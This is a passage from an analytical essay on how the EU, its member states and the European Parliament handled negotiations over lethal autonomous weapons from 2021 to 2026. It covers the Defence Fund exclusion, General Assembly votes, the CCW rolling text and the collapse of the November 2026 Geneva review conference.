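Each change to Parliament's version narrowed the exclusion. A drone that hunts people and that no operator can stop is ineligible for EU funding. If its makers add a video link and an abort button, there is arguably a "possibility" of control, and the project may qualify even if an army later flies the drone with nobody watching. A weapon that seeks out radar stations may also qualify because it is aimed at equipment, though it could well kill the crew. The exception for countermeasures protects systems like the ship's gun, as the EPP had wanted in 2018. Member states can still develop any of these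 weapons with their own money.

Even so, the exclusion is binding, unlike the advisory texts. The Commission must refuse to fund an excluded project, even if ministers support it. The fund also rests on ordinary EU law, so the Court of Justice can review these decisions, which it mostly cannot do in foreign policy.

How well the rule works depends on the checks. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), applicants assess the ethics of their own project. The Commission screens that assessment with independent experts and examines serious cases further before it signs a contract. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups opposed to the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and complains of secrecy. ENAAT opposes the fund's purpose, but its criticism of the self-assessments is fair because the company seeking the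 money supplies most of the information.

Turek argues that governments which had disputed "meaningful human control" in international talks now accepted it as a workable legal test. France's vote gives this some support, since the regulation contained the word "meaningful", which France had called imprecise. But the governments were voting on a fund worth billions, and they gave up little by accepting the exclusion. Seven weeks later they left "meaningful" out of the letter to Pecsteen. Badell and Schmitt also found that the negotiations over the fund had not changed how the EU delegation or the member states acted in Geneva.

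### The review conference of December 2021

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, had to decide whether to let states negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that most parties at the experts' meeting in September and October had called for a new legally binding instrument, while a minority considered existing law sufficient. It argued that supporters should negotiate elsewhere if the conference refused a mandate. Parliament's June paragraph was compatible with that approach, but the EU's letter treated the CCW as the place for the talks.

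The EU, as an observer, had little part in the decision, and its agreed text took no position on a mandate. Badell and Schmitt had noticed the EU turning to more practical help, such as funding the CCW's meetings and secretariat. They also hoped that France, which was due to chair the conference, might move towards a compromise. A French ambassador, Yann Hwang, chaired it, but he could not overrule an objection. Human Rights Watch (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly used the consensus rule to stop treaty negotiations.

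The experts had finished their work a few days earlier without agreeing on substantive recommendations. The conference gave them ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures, again by consensus, but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

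## 2022 to 2026: General Assembly votes, a silent recommendation and the Geneva review conference

### The two-tier approach and the rolling text

After 2021, most governments that wanted new law settled on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest. A ship's gun in automatic mode would presumably be restricted, perhaps with limits on where and for how long the crew could leave it running. A drone that hunts people through a town, with nobody able to stop it, could be prohibited.

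Parliament's ban fits this scheme fairly well, since weapons without meaningful human control could make up the first tier. But states could also limit that tier to weapons that no army could ever use lawfully, which would add almost nothing to existing law. At consultations in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and every system that does not allow for meaningful human control, according to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the Geneva talks.

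In 2023 the CCW parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a non-binding document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put the elements into a draft in 2024 and kept revising it until 2026, so diplomats called it the rolling text. In a working paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) described it as following the two-tier approach, and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle. The phrase combines "judgement", the word used in the US defence department's policy, with "control", the word most Europeans wanted. It doesn't specify how much control is enough, since that depends on the context.

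### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly took up the subject in 2023, on a proposal led by Austria. It has returned to it every autumn since.

| Year | Text | Main request | For / against / abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Resolution 78/241 | The UN Secretary-General should collect views and report on them | 152 / 4 / 11 |
| 2024 | Resolution 79/62 | Two days of consultations in New York; the Geneva experts should finish early | 166 / 3 / 15 |
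| 2025 | Resolution 80/57 | CCW parties should complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 / 6 / 7 |
| 2026 | Draft L.37 (First Committee vote only) | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 / 5 / 9 |

The Assembly itself did not ask for a ban in any of these texts. The 2023 request was mostly a survey. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the Secretary-General was to gather opinions from governments, international organisations and civil society on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. Egypt's representative told the committee that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

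The 2024 resolution went further. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) added informal consultations alongside the Geneva talks, which countries outside the CCW and campaigners could attend. It also called on the experts to finish "preferably by the end of 2025", a year before their mandate ran out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained. They may have disliked the prospect of a forum competing with Geneva, or any new limit on weapons while Russia was at war nearby. In den Bosch briefed the consultations in 2025 and told delegates that "some divergences still persist" in the rolling text, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025).

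A year later the sponsors asked for less. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December, provides for no further consultations in New York. It also leaves out international criminal law, which the October draft had listed among the bodies of law that apply to these weapons. It notes the Secretary-General's calls to "commence" negotiations on a binding instrument, whereas the 2024 resolution noted his calls to urgently "conclude" them. Abstentions fell by half, perhaps partly because the wording was softer.

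Four EU governments (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta) were among the first sponsors of the 2025 draft. The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists ten later sponsors, none of them from the EU. The list is short for a draft whose only request was for work "with a view to" negotiations.

The 2026 request was the most direct. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the First Committee passed it on 29 October, with only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voting against. No EU government voted against it, though some may have been among the nine that abstained. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

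### What the EU and its members asked for

The EU's governments had an agreed line by November 2025. In a working paper for that month's meeting of the CCW parties, the European Union (2025) and eight other European states, including Norway and Ukraine, restated their support for the two-tier approach. They said people must keep context-appropriate judgement and control over the weapons and remain accountable for decisions to use force. They called the CCW the relevant forum and expected it to deliver "concrete results by the end of 2026".

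This was closer to Parliament's position than the EU's letter of June 2021 had been. Supporting a two-tier approach means accepting that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons, and the governments had now set a date. But they still did not ask for a treaty. "Concrete results" could mean a protocol, but could equally mean a declaration that did not change any army's plans.

Many EU members were willing to go further on their own. At the same meeting, 44 states declared that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to start. Fifteen were EU members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. All but Hungary had already backed the first version of the declaration, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

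France's presence on the list is surprising, because it told the experts in 2018 that a treaty was neither realistic nor desirable. Its position may have changed less than it appears to have, because the states offered to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it should be legally binding. A government that wanted a political declaration could therefore sign too.

The twelve missing members were Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The Netherlands probably stayed off the list because its ambassador was chairing the talks. Malta had sponsored the General Assembly's resolution weeks before, so its absence is little evidence of opposition. The twelve include all five members that had abstained in New York in 2024, and the absence of those five looks less accidental.

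### The recommendation of May 2026

When Parliament adopted its recommendation on the General Assembly's 81st session on 20 May 2026, 15 EU governments had said they were ready to negotiate, 12 had not, and the review conference was six months away. Parliament could have addressed this disagreement, but the recommendation does not mention autonomous weapons.

It was probably the first such recommendation in five years. The only earlier one that the European Parliament cites is from June 2021 and covers the 75th and 76th sessions, which suggests that it adopted none for the 77th to the 80th. If so, the General Assembly passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons without Parliament first advising the Council through a recommendation, the channel meant for that purpose.

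Arms control takes up one point, 1(ar), out of more than fifty. Members warned of a new arms race, driven largely by the nuclear build-up of Russia, China and North Korea, and called on all nuclear-armed states to stop expanding their arsenals. They asked for stronger instruments against chemical and biological weapons, and for the Council to "safeguard and reinforce the multilateral frameworks governing non-proliferation and arms control". On a generous reading, those frameworks include the CCW, but members gave no guidance here on whether to support a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

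Members included the border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia and journalists with Taiwanese passports who want to attend UN events, so lack of room cannot explain the omission of autonomous weapons. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council, the Commission and the Vice-President of the Commission*, does not mention point 1(ar). Arms control in general was evidently a minor concern next to Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and the UN's finances.

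The division of labour among committees may explain part of the omission, because the Foreign Affairs Committee has had less reason to raise arms control since the defence committee took it over. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because individual members introduced the subject through amendments in 2021, and any of them could have tried again in 2026. Either nobody did or a majority rejected their amendments. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made it much easier for the EPP to defend its old worry that Europe would restrict itself while others armed.

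The vote, 369 to 160 with 112 abstentions, does not help to choose between these explanations. The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats and Renew cast 340 of the votes in favour. The Greens, who had pressed for the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons, mostly abstained (35 of 47), and 31 of the Left's 43 voting members were against. Both groups could have objected to more prominent parts of the text, so their votes are weak evidence of a protest at the missing paragraph.

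Two other requests look odd given this omission. Members wanted a qualified majority of the General Assembly to be able to override a Security Council veto, but they did not mention the Geneva talks, where each of the 128 parties has something close to a veto. They also asked the governments to work towards "a permanent seat for the EU in every multilateral forum", though by November the EU was struggling to keep its right to speak in one of those forums.

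### The experts reach agreement

In den Bosch issued another version of the rolling text on 5 June, 16 days after Parliament's vote. He put it into a draft report in July, added his own suggestions in August and opened the last session on 31 August by reminding delegates that they had 30 hours of meeting time left, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. He allowed no general debate, saying that delegates already knew each other's positions.

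Support for negotiating had grown considerably. Brazil repeated the joint statement, this time for 47 countries, which said that they "continue to consider" the text a basis for negotiations. Most of the 15 EU members probably remained among them. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had taken this view by 4 September. The African members of the convention made up much of the increase. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. The organisation belongs to the campaign for a treaty, but it notes that some of the 76 had not yet backed a legally binding instrument.

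The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to in den Bosch's later statement to the conference's preparatory committee (transcript in United Nations, 2026). Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the result the next day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as defining the weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. This was an achievement after twelve years of arguing about definitions, but Russia and the United States had let the text through partly because it committed them to nothing. The review conference was left to decide what to do with the elements.

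### Russia objects to the EU speaking

The EU has taken part in CCW meetings as an observer since 1995. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU regularly used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. Its November 2025 paper, for instance, contains more words about Russia's war than about autonomous weapons.

Russia responded at the experts' last session, where its delegate accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that observers would not "politicise" the work or accuse any state party. If they did, Russia would regard its agreement as void. In den Bosch took note, and the session continued.

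On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW conferences, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole segment would have to stop if any state party complained of a breach.

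Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, objected that this would give each state "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and other members argued that it would take power away from the conference president. They had a good case, since Russia could have silenced the Red Cross and every campaign group present by complaining about one EU sentence on Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom also objected to the conditions, although the United States disagreed with the Europeans on substance.

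Russia's complaint had some basis. The EU was attending talks on weapons law as a guest and used them to criticize a full member. Its 27 governments could have made the same speeches from their own seats. But the dispute also suited Russia, which did not want negotiations, because arguing over the agenda left less time to discuss the mandate. Reaching Critical Will had already described how states used such procedural objections to prevent substantial debate at earlier CCW meetings.

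### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with competing plans for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Belgium warned that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

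The three EU members in the group of seven were asking for roughly what Parliament had asked for in 2018 and 2021. The EU's agreed position called only for concrete results and a two-tier approach, so that week Ireland had to defend the Union's right to speak while promoting a treaty that the Union had never collectively requested.

Russia and the United States preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Both have long argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. They are partly right, since those laws forbid attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine does the aiming, and the General Assembly has reaffirmed that armies must not use a weapon that cannot comply with them. But the existing rules do not settle how much a person must know, decide or be able to stop before an attack counts as theirs, and the rolling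 text was supposed to fill this gap. Russia had good reason to favour the forum, because it could block any decision there. In October 2025 it had told the First Committee that it remained committed to the convention and welcomed the experts' "meaningful work", according to a United Nations transcript.

On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots). The conference was due to end on Friday, but delegates talked through the night, and the attempt to agree on a negotiating mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

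Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

The change of verb probably matters less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention and could vote if consensus failed, and neither is true under the Geneva mandate. Schialer's draft had named a protocol as the goal. Once that became "an instrument", Russia and the United States could spend the coming sessions arguing for guidelines while staying within the mandate.

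Supporters of a treaty were angry. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using such technology. The law professor Ziegler (2026) was more restrained, titling his article *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to support a mandate for a protocol and to reject anything without a specified outcome as a waste of resources. States accepted a mandate without one anyway, presumably because the alternative was no mandate at all.

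The subtitle of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is "We must take the issue elsewhere". Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined them.

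This would be awkward for the EU because all 27 governments have agreed that the CCW is the relevant forum. Austria, Belgium and Ireland would have to change that position or act without the others. The mine ban treaty is also a less encouraging model in Europe than it used to be. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it since 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Of the five, only Finland had signed the statement in favour of negotiating on autonomous weapons.
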